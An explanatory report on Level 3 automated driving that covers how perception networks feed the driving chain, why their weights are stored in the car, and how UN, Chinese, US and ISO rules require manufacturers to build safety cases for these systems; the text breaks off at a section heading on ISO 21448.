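# Level 3 automated driving: the safety case for perception networks and the risk of their being copied

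## What is Level 3 driving, and what does its perception network do?

In Level 3 driving, a car drives itself under set conditions, and the person in the driver's seat may look away from the road but must take over on request. The term comes from J3016, a classification of driving automation published by SAE International (formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers). Most Level 3 cars so far have been luxury saloons that can drive themselves in motorway traffic jams. They rely on perception networks, neural networks that use data from cameras, radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) to identify objects, lanes, signs and free space. No human checks the networks' output while the system is driving.

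### The SAE levels

J3016 has six levels. For a perception network the important step is the one from Level 2 to Level 3.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or intervenes for a moment, as in emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout and corrects errors at once |
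| 3 | Does all the driving under set conditions | May look away, but takes over on request |
| 4 | Does all the driving under set conditions and reaches a safe state unaided | Nothing while those conditions hold |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a human could | Nothing |

Waymo's driverless taxis operate at Level 4. Carmakers advertise "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" systems, but J3016 doesn't define these levels, and the driver must still supervise.

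Whether the driver's hands are on the wheel does not reliably indicate the level of automation. According to BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series*, drivers using the company's Highway Assistant may let go of the wheel at up to 130 km/h, but the system is Level 2 because they must watch the road, and a camera monitors whether they do. BMW's Level 3 system, Personal Pilot L3, worked only up to 60 km/h, but its users could edit e-mails or stream videos. S&P Global (2026) notes that the law in mainland China forbids hands-free driving even at Level 3.

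A Level 2 system steers, accelerates and brakes, while the driver watches the surroundings and responds to them. At Level 3, the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, also watches and responds. It works only within its operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and traffic its maker designed it for. The ODD can be narrow. BMWBLOG reported that BMW's system did not work in roadworks, at toll plazas, in rain or in wintry conditions below 3°C.

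The person becomes what J3016 calls a "fallback-ready user". They need not watch the road, but must stay in the seat, awake and able to respond to a takeover request. This is the signal that they must resume driving, which the BMW gave with a combination of lights and sounds. If nobody responds, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, which in the BMW was a controlled stop. J3016 does not strictly require this manoeuvre at Level 3, but the UN approval rules do.

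A takeover request helps only with problems that the system detects. Heavy rain or the end of the mapped motorway can trigger one in good time. If the perception network misses a lorry standing in the lane, the rest of the software treats the lane as empty and issues no request. A Level 2 driver might still see the lorry and brake, but Level 3 allows the driver to be reading e-mail.

Even after a prompt request to take over, the person needs some time to regain control, and at 95 km/h a car covers about 130 metres in five seconds. *From 'hands-free' to 'eyes-off'* (St. John and Householder, 2026) describes a simulator near Detroit where General Motors (GM) is studying this delay. Volunteers play the phone game Candy Crush while the simulated car drives, and researchers record their eye movements, their heart rate and how many seconds they take to regain full control. GM also wants to find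 out whether people leave the system alone when it can handle the situation.

When the driver no longer has to watch the road, responsibility also shifts towards the manufacturer. Liability depends on national law and on whether the driver ignored a request to take over, but S&P Global simplifies this to say that the manufacturer is liable from Level 3 upwards. It gives this liability as one reason for the industry's caution.

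### From the camera to the brakes

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 95 km/h and a lorry has stopped in its lane. A camera behind the windscreen typically captures around 30 frames a second, so the car moves almost 90 centimetres between frames. Each frame is a grid of several million numbers recording the brightness of red, green and blue light. A small processor corrects the exposure and colour, then passes the grid to the perception network.

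The network transforms the grid in layers. Early layers respond to edges and textures, and later ones combine these into larger patterns such as wheels or the outline of a trailer. The network outputs a box around the lorry with the label "truck", a score between 0 and 1 and perhaps an estimated distance, along with the positions of lane markings and the area of road free to drive on. The score looks like a probability but is often poorly calibrated. Engineers set a threshold below which the software discards a detection. If they set it too low, the car brakes for shadows, and if they set it too high, the car ignores real lorries and drives towards them.

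Fusion then combines the camera's results with those of other sensors. Radar measures distance and relative speed directly and works in fog, but it gives only a rough outline and has difficulty with stationary objects, because bridges and signposts also return echoes. Lidar produces a three-dimensional cloud of points, from which the software can recover the shape of the lorry's rear whatever its colour. Neural networks often process these signals as well. BMW combined cameras, radar, ultrasonic sensors and one lidar with a detailed map and precise satellite positioning. Some designs fuse finished lists of objects, while others merge the signals earlier, inside a shared network. In either case, the designers must decide what happens when lidar indicates an obstacle and the camera network does not. Tracking software then links detections from frame to frame, so that the system can keep track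 of the lorry despite one bad frame.

The planning software uses this description of the scene to predict how the other road users will move and to compute a path and a speed. A controller converts these into brake pressure and steering angle, which electric or hydraulic actuators apply. At Level 3 this last stage needs back-up, because no driver is ready to press the pedal if the braking system fails. WardsAuto reports that turning Mercedes-Benz's current Level 2++ system into a Level 3 one would mainly require fully redundant steering, braking and power supply.

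How far ahead must the perception network detect the lorry? If the whole chain takes a time *t* and the car then brakes at a constant rate *a* from speed *v*, it needs a distance of

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*.

With an illustrative delay of 0.3 seconds and firm braking of 6 m/s², a car needs about 28 metres to stop from 60 km/h, 66 metres from 95 km/h and 120 metres from 130 km/h. Roughly doubling the speed more than quadruples the distance, and a lorry four times as far away covers about a sixteenth as many pixels. Raising a Level 3 system's speed limit therefore makes the network's task considerably harder.

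Some cars combine these stages. Tesla moved to "end-to-end" driving, in which one trained network handles most of the steps from camera images to driving commands, and S&P Global expects the spread of such designs to make later Level 3 programmes more viable. *Mercedes Is Marching Towards Level 4 Autonomy Thanks To Nvidia* (Anderson, 2026) describes another variant, Nvidia's Alpamayo models, which produce an explanation along with the driving decision. Perception is harder to isolate and test in these designs, but they still consist of learned numbers in the car's memory.

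### What weights are and why the car carries them

Those learned numbers are the network's weights. Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs *x* by weights *w*, adds the results together with an offset *b*, and passes the sum through a fixed function *f*:

*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*).

A training program sets the network's weights. It runs the network on recorded road scenes in which people or other software have marked the correct answers, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. It repeats this a vast number of times. In a production car, the weights normally stay fixed until the maker sends an update. The network's layout may be close to a published design, but most of the investment in data, labelling and computing goes into producing the weights.

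Despite that investment, the file that holds the network's weights can be small. Microsoft researchers published ResNet-50, an image network, in 2015, and many later vision systems built on it. It has about 25 million weights, which take up about 25 megabytes at one byte each, a common precision in cars. Production networks vary in size and the newest are far larger, but the weights of a conventional perception network would fit on an ordinary memory card.

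The file is normally stored in the car in flash memory, which keeps its contents without power, on or beside the driving computer. At start-up the computer copies the weights into working memory, and an accelerator chip reads them repeatedly as frames arrive. The weights also travel outside the car whenever a maker distributes a new version. Changan, one of the two makers with a Chinese Level 3 permit, plans to widen its system's operating scope through over-the-air updates (Wu, 2025, *China Grants First Open Road Permits to Two L3 Self-Driving EVs*).

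The perception network has to run on board, because keeping its weights in the maker's data centre and having the car send images there is impractical for driving decisions. A single 8-megapixel camera delivering 30 frames a second at 12 bits per pixel generates nearly 3 gigabits of raw data every second, and a car may have ten cameras. Compression would shrink the stream but lose some detail and add delay. More seriously, a mobile connection has no guaranteed response time and may drop out in a tunnel, where the car must still be able to brake. BMW's system did use a 5G link to the company's cloud, and it received regular map updates, but that kind of data can arrive late without causing a crash. Since the network is on board, every customer who buys the car gets a working copy of it.

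### Safety cases and commercial vehicles

Engineers use a safety case to justify putting such a network in charge. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The top claim might be that an ADS is acceptably safe on German motorways at up to 95 km/h. Narrower claims support it, for instance that the perception network detects stationary vehicles early enough for the car to stop. Each of these rests on evidence such as road tests, simulations or an analysis of possible faults. This structure lets a critic find weaknesses, such as road tests that included few stationary lorries at night. A safety case also depends on assumptions about the world, and evidence from ordinary traffic is of little use for judging how the network handles scenes deliberately arranged to make it fail.

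This report uses "commercial vehicles" to mean all vehicles on sale or in service, whether they carry passengers or goods, although in the trade the term often means vans, lorries and buses. Some regulations also cover both passenger and goods vehicles. China's mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, due to take effect in July 2027, applies to passenger vehicles (category M) and goods vehicles (category N), according to People's Daily Online's *Volkswagen begins Level 3 autonomous driving road tests in east China* (2026).

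### Which systems have reached customers

Honda was the first to offer a Level 3 car, leasing about 100 Legend saloons with a traffic-jam system in Japan from 2021. Mercedes-Benz followed with Drive Pilot for the S-Class and the electric EQS, winning German approval in December 2021 and taking orders from May 2022. This may be why electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* gives the starting date as 2021 and heise's *Autonomous Driving* gives it as 2022. From the end of 2024, Drive Pilot could drive at up to 95 km/h in Germany. The American version, on sale from late 2023 for $2,500 a year, was more limited. It worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, at up to 40 mph (64 km/h), by day and in good weather.

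Mercedes paused its Level 3 system in January 2026. Company spokesman Tobias Mueller, quoted in Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*, said Mercedes did not want to offer a system without much benefit to customers and expected a better one in two or three years. Mercedes representatives also told WardsAuto that state-by-state certification in the US was difficult, and that engineers were working on a Level 3 successor for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h). In October 2026, Anderson inferred from Mercedes's expanded partnership with Nvidia that the company now seems to be skipping Level 3 for Level 4. Mercedes itself had described the plan for a Level 3 successor, but months earlier, so whether it will skip Level 3 remains an open question.

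BMW launched Personal Pilot L3 in March 2024, in Germany only, for €6,000. It dropped the option from the revised 7 Series in spring 2026. Joachim Post, the head of research and development, said demand was too low for the system to be profitable. A BMW spokesperson also told Automotive News, in a comment repeated by Movemnt, that the technology was ready for production but "the expenses associated with validation and regulatory monitoring remain very high". BMW's Level 2 replacement costs about €1,450. CarExpert attributes the price difference to lidar, powerful computers, fleet monitoring, validation and safety certification. In November, Padeanu (2026) reported in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* that the company was still citing weak demand but continuing development.

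Stellantis shelved its AutoDrive programme in 2025, before it reached customers. S&P Global attributes the decision to cost, limited interest from buyers and, again, the complexity of validation. It concludes that the first Level 3 systems worked technically but could not cover their costs. None of these companies cited a safety failure. That is weak evidence of safety, because there were few cars and most of them drove slowly, but BMW's remark suggests that proving a system safe is a substantial part of its price. Withdrawing the option does not remove the software from cars already sold. Dnistran found it unclear what would happen to existing Drive Pilot customers, but their cars still contain the system's networks unless Mercedes deletes the software.

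China moved the other way in December 2025, when its industry ministry granted conditional permits to two electric saloons for use in congested traffic in a single lane. Changan's Deepal SL03 may drive itself at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing, and BAIC's Arcfox Alpha S at up to 80 km/h in Beijing. An official at the BAIC subsidiary that makes the Arcfox told Wu that earlier "L3 licences" had only allowed testing. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Issues First Batch of L3 Dedicated License Plates* (2025) records plates for only three cars, which may use the function on specified stretches of three expressways; elsewhere the vehicle's software disables it. This was a supervised pilot, not general sale to private buyers. By October 2026 the ministry was working on a second batch of approvals, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation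 co-op grows* (2026).

Volkswagen's October 2026 permit for public roads in Hefei covers only testing and data collection. It does not allow the company to sell Level 3 cars, and Volkswagen did not disclose the size of the fleet or which roads it may use (Lambert, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*, 2026). The company is aiming for deliveries in the second half of 2027 (China Daily, *VW targets rollout of L3 capabilities in China in 2027*, 2026). On 2 December 2026, BYD announced a permit to test at up to 120 km/h, and one of its senior vice presidents has said that commercial Level 3 could arrive in 2028 (TechNode, *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h*, 2026).

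The next planned launch in the United States is also in 2028, when GM plans to introduce its eyes-off system on the Cadillac Escalade IQ. *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (Walford, 2026) reports that full-size SUVs and pickups are to follow, though GM gave no date for them. Movemnt puts GM's test fleet at 200 vehicles. St. John and Householder wrote in October 2026 that no passenger vehicle with eyes-off technology was in production, which fits the withdrawals in Europe and America but seems to overlook the Chinese pilots. Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at the research firm Telemetry, told them that a group of companies is aiming for 2028 with systems that work at highway speeds and on more roads, and that it "remains to be seen" where GM will be able to offer its own.

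## What must a manufacturer prove before a Level 3 car may be sold?

What GM or Volkswagen will have to prove depends on where it wants to sell. In the European Union and Japan, an authority must approve a new type of vehicle before it goes on sale, and China also requires approval. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal standard yet covers automated driving. The UN regulation that now applies to Level 3 combines fixed tests with an audit of the manufacturer's safety work, but two UN instruments and a Chinese standard from the summer of 2026 give the safety case a much larger role.

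### UN Regulation No. 157

Germany approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping systems. These systems keep a vehicle in its lane and control its speed for long periods without input from the driver. The regulation (United Nations, 2023) restricts them to roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic, which in practice means motorways and similar roads.

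The regulation took effect in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, enough for traffic jams. Germany had proposed 130 km/h in September 2020, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. An amendment in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h. A system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre, for instance to reach the hard shoulder. BMW's system stayed at 60 km/h, while Mercedes needed the amendment to reach 95 km/h.

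To obtain approval, the manufacturer gives the authority a description of the system, documents explaining its basic design, and a representative vehicle. A technical service, a testing organisation that works for the authority, audits the manufacturer's safety analysis and tests the vehicle on a track and on public roads. Other parties that apply the regulation then recognise the approval. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 such parties, including the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom, but not China or the United States.

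Several requirements directly affect the perception network. The manufacturer must declare how far ahead the system can reliably recognise a target, and this detection range limits the speed at which the system may operate. The regulation sets the minimum range at 46 metres for 60 km/h, 90 metres for 100 km/h and 150 metres for 130 km/h. These minimums assume braking at 5 m/s². At that rate a car needs about 130 metres to stop from 130 km/h, so a range of 150 metres leaves roughly half a second to react. The technical service checks the declared range on a track, and the manufacturer must show that ageing will not reduce the sensors' range below the minimum during the system's lifetime.

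Another clause of No. 157 states that "a single perception malfunction without failure should not induce hazardous event". This means the car should remain safe when every component works but the system misreads a scene. The clause sets no numerical limit. The manufacturer describes its design strategies and has to satisfy the technical service, which acts as auditor, that they are safe.

### Takeover requests, stopping and data recording

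A takeover request (a "transition demand" in No. 157) must leave enough time for a safe handover. For an event known in advance, such as the car's motorway exit, the system must make the request early enough to stop the car before that point even if the driver never responds. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks or a load falling from a lorry, it must make the request as soon as it detects the event. The car's own displays stop showing films or e-mail as soon as the request starts. Within four seconds, the warning must intensify and include something the driver can feel, such as a vibration.

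If the driver still does not respond, the system begins the minimal risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than ten seconds after the takeover request starts. It may begin the manoeuvre immediately only if the system or the vehicle has a severe fault. The system must keep driving during those ten seconds. At 130 km/h the car covers 361 metres in that time, more than twice the minimum detection range, so a takeover request cannot be relied on to avoid an obstacle that the network first detects at 150 metres, and the system must brake without the driver's help.

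During the manoeuvre the car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop. It is meant to brake no harder than 4 m/s², and braking at that rate from 130 km/h takes about 163 metres. If the car can change lanes, it heads for the least risky stopping place in the circumstances. Otherwise it stops in its own lane. The system then stays off until the driver restarts the car.

The car must also check that somebody can respond. It issues a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must find at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and issues a takeover request at most 15 seconds later. With the ten-second wait, a compliant car may therefore drive on for 55 seconds after the last sign that its driver is awake before it begins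 to stop.

A data recorder stores an entry for each activation, takeover request, emergency manoeuvre, minimal risk manoeuvre and detected collision. Each entry records the reason for the event, the date, the time to the nearest second and information that identifies the software version. Where the law permits, investigators can read the data through the car's diagnostic port. The entries help establish whether the system or the person was driving. The recorder is not required to store camera images or the network's detections, so investigators may not be able to tell from it alone why a car failed to brake for a stationary lorry.

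Beyond its specific rules, No. 157 requires that an active system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". In conditions those rules do not cover, the system must minimise risks at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could. An annex offers models of an attentive driver's performance as guidance, but manufacturers do not have to use them.

### The cut-in rule in numbers

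One of the specific rules concerns a vehicle that cuts in. Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 95 km/h when a slower car from the next lane moves in front of it. The time to collision (TTC) is the gap between the two cars divided by the closing speed *v*, the difference between their speeds. The system must avoid a collision if, at the moment of intrusion,

TTC > *v*/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s.

The moment of intrusion comes when the outside of the other car's front tyre crosses a line 30 centimetres past the lane marking.

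The formula comes from dividing the stopping distance given earlier, *vt* + *v*²/2*a*, by the closing speed *v*. With *a* set at 6 m/s², this gives a time of *t* + *v*/(2 × 6). The 0.35 seconds serves as *t* and allows for the delay before the brakes take effect. The formula assumes that the car brakes hard, since 6 m/s² is above the 5 m/s² beyond which No. 157 classes braking as an emergency manoeuvre.

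If the other car is doing 59 km/h, the closing speed is 36 km/h, or 10 m/s. The threshold is then 10/12 + 0.35, or about 1.18 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 11.8 metres. The required gap grows quickly with the closing speed:

| Closing speed | TTC above which the system must avoid a collision | Corresponding gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 0.77 s | 3.8 m |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 1.18 s | 11.8 m |
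| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 1.60 s | 24.0 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 2.02 s | 40.3 m |

The rule applies only if the other car holds its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before intrusion. A camera running at 30 frames a second captures 21 or 22 frames in that time. The perception software must work out from these frames that the car is changing lanes and not drifting within its own.

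With a gap of 8 metres, the TTC is 0.8 seconds, and the rule no longer requires the system to avoid the collision. By the formula's figures, the car would close 3.5 metres of the gap during the delay, brake over the remaining 4.5 metres and hit the other car at a relative speed of about 24 km/h. The system must not switch itself off in such a case, and the manufacturer has to demonstrate in the audit that it does not.

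A technical service can measure all these quantities and determine whether the car passed. Other rules are similarly concrete, requiring the car to stop behind a stationary vehicle, avoid a leading vehicle that brakes as hard as it can and, at up to 60 km/h, avoid an unobstructed pedestrian crossing its path. But each rule covers one kind of event, and a network that recognises the vehicle used in the test may still miss an unusual trailer.

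### The two UN instruments of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body responsible for No. 157, adopted two much broader regulations on automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement in which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals, while Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China. They share most of their technical content but take effect in different ways.

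No. 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported an expected delay of roughly one month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of the parties object, the regulation will take effect around 30 January 2027. The GTR has no comparable date for manufacturers. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), each party to the 1998 agreement now decides through its own procedures whether to adopt all or part of the GTR, and a party that concludes it cannot do so must give its reasons in writing.

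The notice does not withdraw No. 157, which the UN amended in January 2026, so the two regulations will exist side by side. No. 157 covers only lane keeping on motorway-like roads, and lane changes for systems capable of them. No. 185 covers the whole driving task in whatever ODD the manufacturer defines, and GlobalAutoRegs lists it as applying to cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. Approval under No. 185 will not be enough everywhere. Gardner (2026), a lawyer at the British firm Shoosmiths, notes that the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a national system of authorisation and licensing.

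The new rules first require a manufacturer to operate a safety management system, the procedures and responsibilities through which it finds and controls risks from development until long after sale. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley's analysis of the January draft of the GTR, describes periodic independent audits of this system, both internal and external. The manufacturer must also define the ODD in detail, including its geographic limits and lighting conditions.

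The manufacturer must then test the ADS in simulation, on a track and on real roads. In simulation, engineers can repeat a dangerous cut-in thousands of times, but a simulated camera image may differ from a real one in ways that affect the network. The manufacturer must therefore show that its simulator is credible and explain its limitations. According to Sidley, authorities would assess whether the test environments are suitable and could require demonstrations, audits or further tests.

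The safety case, which Sidley calls the draft's "center of gravity", brings the results together. Its top claim is that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk. The supporting arguments must cover normal driving, critical situations and failures, and one argument must justify relying on the perception network.

The manufacturer's duties continue after the car is sold. It must monitor how the ADS performs, investigate safety-relevant occurrences, report them to the authority and use what it learns to update its hazard analysis. Every vehicle also needs a data recorder. The safety case relies partly on predictions, such as that the car will rarely encounter stationary lorries in the dark, and reports from the fleet can show that a prediction was wrong.

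The rules set few fixed limits for judging all this. Sidley found no quantitative performance requirements in the January draft, which instead contains broad duties such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". The co-chair of the group that wrote the drafts said in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

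General wording can leave unclear what the network has to recognise. In May 2026 the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". The experts noted that an annex already lists animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some asked whether the change would require a car to respond to insects, and the experts left the question for a later meeting.

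A guidance document is meant to settle some of these points. The UN's working party on automated vehicles adopted it in September 2026, and a revised version followed in November. The online guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) notes that the document is not binding and still needs final adoption by the World Forum. It also reports that seven parties, including China, the EU and the United States, have proposed a second phase of work on both instruments, with final drafts due by January 2029. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), called the rules "the beginning of an evolving regulatory framework".

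### China's GB 44721-2026

China published its mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027, replacing a voluntary standard from 2024, and does not cover automated parking. SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards for European companies, reports in *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* (2026) that the industry ministry will enforce the standard through type approval. The two Level 3 saloons with conditional permits received them in 2025, before the standard was published.

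Compliance involves three checks:

- Assessors review whether the company can manage safety throughout design, production and use.
- They audit the safety documents for the particular system.
- Independent laboratories run confirmatory tests on a track, on roads and in simulation. Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) identifies a separate national standard for each of these three kinds of test.

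The safety documents must describe the system's functions, its architecture and operating principles, the risks it creates and the measures that reduce them. *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* (Xiao and Ge, 2026) reports that the standard devotes a 17-page appendix to compiling these documents. A safety case also needs an argument that the measures are sufficient. IGARR's March summary, *China* (2026), lists "assessment of safety case" among the standard's methods, so regulators presumably expect such an argument. They may also return periodically to review the company's safety management.

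China requires the system to be at least as safe as a competent and attentive driver, which is almost the same benchmark as the UN's. Cui Dongshu, secretary-general of the China Passenger Car Association, told Xiao and Ge that this would help stop carmakers from treating customers as test subjects. *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (Cheng, 2026) adds that Level 3 cars must monitor whether the driver is ready to take over, and that manufacturers must explain the system's limits in manuals, on websites and on the car's displays.

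The similarity to the UN rules is deliberate. In January, a Chinese representative told the UN working party that the national rule built on the draft GTR and added more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). One addition is a uniform set of test scenarios, which the ministry highlighted in a statement reproduced in Zhitong Finance's *The mandatory national standard "Safety Requirements for Autonomous Driving Systems"* (2026). The Chinese rule therefore relies more on standardised tests than the GTR does, though both include a review of the manufacturer's safety documents.

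A draft revision of China's road traffic law, published in August 2026, would also require automated vehicles to pass a test of compliance with traffic rules before a manufacturer could produce or import them. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports that a mandatory standard for conducting this test is in draft. The revision would hold the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations committed while the system was driving, unless the company could prove that the automated function was not involved.

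### Self-certification in the United States

In the United States, a manufacturer can sell a Level 3 car without federal approval once it certifies that the car meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which NHTSA writes. None of these standards specifically covers automated driving, so a Level 3 car with ordinary controls can meet them without any outside check of its perception network. States impose their own requirements, which is why Mercedes complained about state-by-state certification.

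Once cars are on the road, NHTSA requires reports of certain incidents involving Level 2 systems and ADSs, and it can investigate suspected defects and order recalls. NHTSA (2026) sought to renew the reporting programme with streamlined requirements that focus on safety-critical information. *Technical Translation Research* (NHTSA, 2025) examines how 81 existing standards apply to automated and other unconventional vehicles. This work may make certification easier, but it does not create a test of how well a car drives itself.

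The GTR is unlikely to change this soon. US officials helped develop it, but Sidley judges that the country "almost certainly will not" write it into federal regulations. Federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective, so that manufacturers can determine for themselves whether they comply, and a safety case is hard to fit into that system. Sidley also describes the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026 that would clarify and expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and aim to replace the states' differing rules with a federal framework.

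### What each authority sees, and who judges

| Rules | What the authority sees before sale | Who judges | What it sees after sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN No. 157, in force | Design documents, a safety audit, track and road tests | Technical service and approval authority | Production checks, normally every two years |
| UN No. 185, due around 30 January 2027 | Safety management, the safety case, results from simulation, track and road | The authority that grants approval | The manufacturer's monitoring and incident reports |
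| China's GB 44721-2026, from 1 July 2027 | Safety management, safety documents, independent test results | Industry ministry, with independent laboratories | Periodic reviews of safety management |
| US federal rules | No submission on automated driving | The manufacturer | Incident reports and any defect investigations |

The UN system places responsibility on the authority that grants the approval. During the drafting of No. 185, Switzerland asked whether the provisions on approval authorities' competencies also applied to authorities that receive another country's approval. The United Kingdom's representative replied that they applied only to the authority granting it, GlobalAutoRegs reports. Mutual recognition spares a manufacturer from repeating the work in dozens of countries, but one authority's mistake can affect every country that accepts its approval. Since the safety case requires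 more interpretation than a track test, a manufacturer might also be tempted to apply to the authority it expects to be most lenient.

### Why judge an argument when a test is clearer?

With fixed tests, everybody knows in advance what counts as a pass, and two competent laboratories should reach the same result. But the tests cover only the situations their designers chose, and a manufacturer that knows them can tune its system to pass. The main reason for asking the manufacturer for a safety case as well is that an ADS has to deal with far more combinations of road, weather and traffic than any list of tests can contain.

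A safety case can also address the weaknesses of a particular design. The manufacturer needs to explain convincingly how a car without lidar will detect a dark, stationary lorry at night, or what a car with lidar will do when lidar and camera disagree. It would be hard to design one standard test that covers both problems well. Because the manufacturer has to state its assumptions, monitoring after sale can reveal which of them were wrong.

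The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the US carmakers' trade association, states the opposing view most clearly in its comments on the draft GTR. It argues that "competent and careful" has no objective measure, and that rules about a company's processes depend on the people applying them, even with an outside reviewer. It also found no threshold for "sufficient" validation, so a manufacturer could face open-ended demands for testing. It adds that outside testers may lack the technical capacity to assess an ADS across complex real-world scenarios.

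The association supported adopting the GTR even though its members would bear the costs of the rules. Its point about measurement is sound. Suppose, for illustration, that a manufacturer models the careful driver as someone who reacts in 0.75 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². At a closing speed of 10 m/s, that driver avoids a collision if the TTC is above 1.58 seconds. If the model driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the threshold rises to 2.33 seconds. A system that needs a TTC of 2 seconds is worse than the first driver and better than the second, so whether it meets the benchmark depends on which model the manufacturer chooses.

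The British government identified the same gap. In May 2026 it proposed using the guidance to ask manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply the benchmark, because they might compare the system with a model driver or assess its behaviour some other way. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises the proposal. An explanation would make a weak choice of model easier to criticise, but the assessor would still have to decide whether to accept that choice.

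The association's proposals would solve only part of the problem. It wants objective measures for defined scenarios, which would make results easier to compare but would still not cover situations outside those scenarios. It also wants to replace the ban on causing collisions with a ban on "unreasonable risk". That would be fairer when a car cannot avoid a crash, but deciding what is "unreasonable" takes at least as much judgement as deciding what is "careful".

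Combining the two methods, as No. 157 and the Chinese standard do, seems the most defensible choice. Fixed tests can rule out a car that fails at basic tasks, and the safety case can cover conditions the tests leave out. Assessors must still understand neural networks well enough to question the evidence. If a manufacturer claims that its network detects stationary vehicles early enough, the assessor must decide which vehicles, distances and lighting conditions the evidence has to cover, how many errors are acceptable, and whether to examine the network's inner workings as well as its outputs.

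## How is a perception network argued to be safe?

No standard sets a limit on how many stationary lorries a perception network may miss, so each manufacturer has to propose a limit, defend it and show that its network meets it. Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) guide this work. ISO 26262 covers faults in electronics and software, ISO 21448 covers the limitations of a system that has no fault, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

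### Why ISO 26262 fits a network badly

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk caused by malfunctions. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), malfunctions include random hardware faults, such as a memory cell that flips from 0 to 1, and systematic faults, such as a programming mistake present in every car. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the car is exposed to it and how easily the driver could control it. The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) gives perception for autonomous driving as an example of level D and calls compliance a major hurdle for AI-based systems.

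The main difficulty is the specification. For a brake controller, an engineer can write down the pressure it must reach and the time allowed. Programmers write code to meet that requirement, reviewers trace each part of the code back to it, and any departure from it is a malfunction. The requirement "recognise a pedestrian" is much less precise. It should presumably include a child half hidden by a parked car and someone carrying a mattress, but exclude a photograph of a person on the side of a bus. Nobody can write a rule that covers every arrangement of pixels that should count, so developers train a network on examples instead. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend such a system to do and the requirements they write down.

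A network that misses a pedestrian may therefore contain no fault in the ISO 26262 sense. The chip works, the software runs as written, and the weights are the ones that training produced. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, add that traditional safety cases rely on the same inputs producing the same outputs. That is a serious problem for the generative models they discuss, but a perception network with fixed weights normally gives the same answer for the same image, so its lack of a specification matters more. ISO 26262 still applies to the chip, the memory and the conventional software around the network.

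### What ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 add

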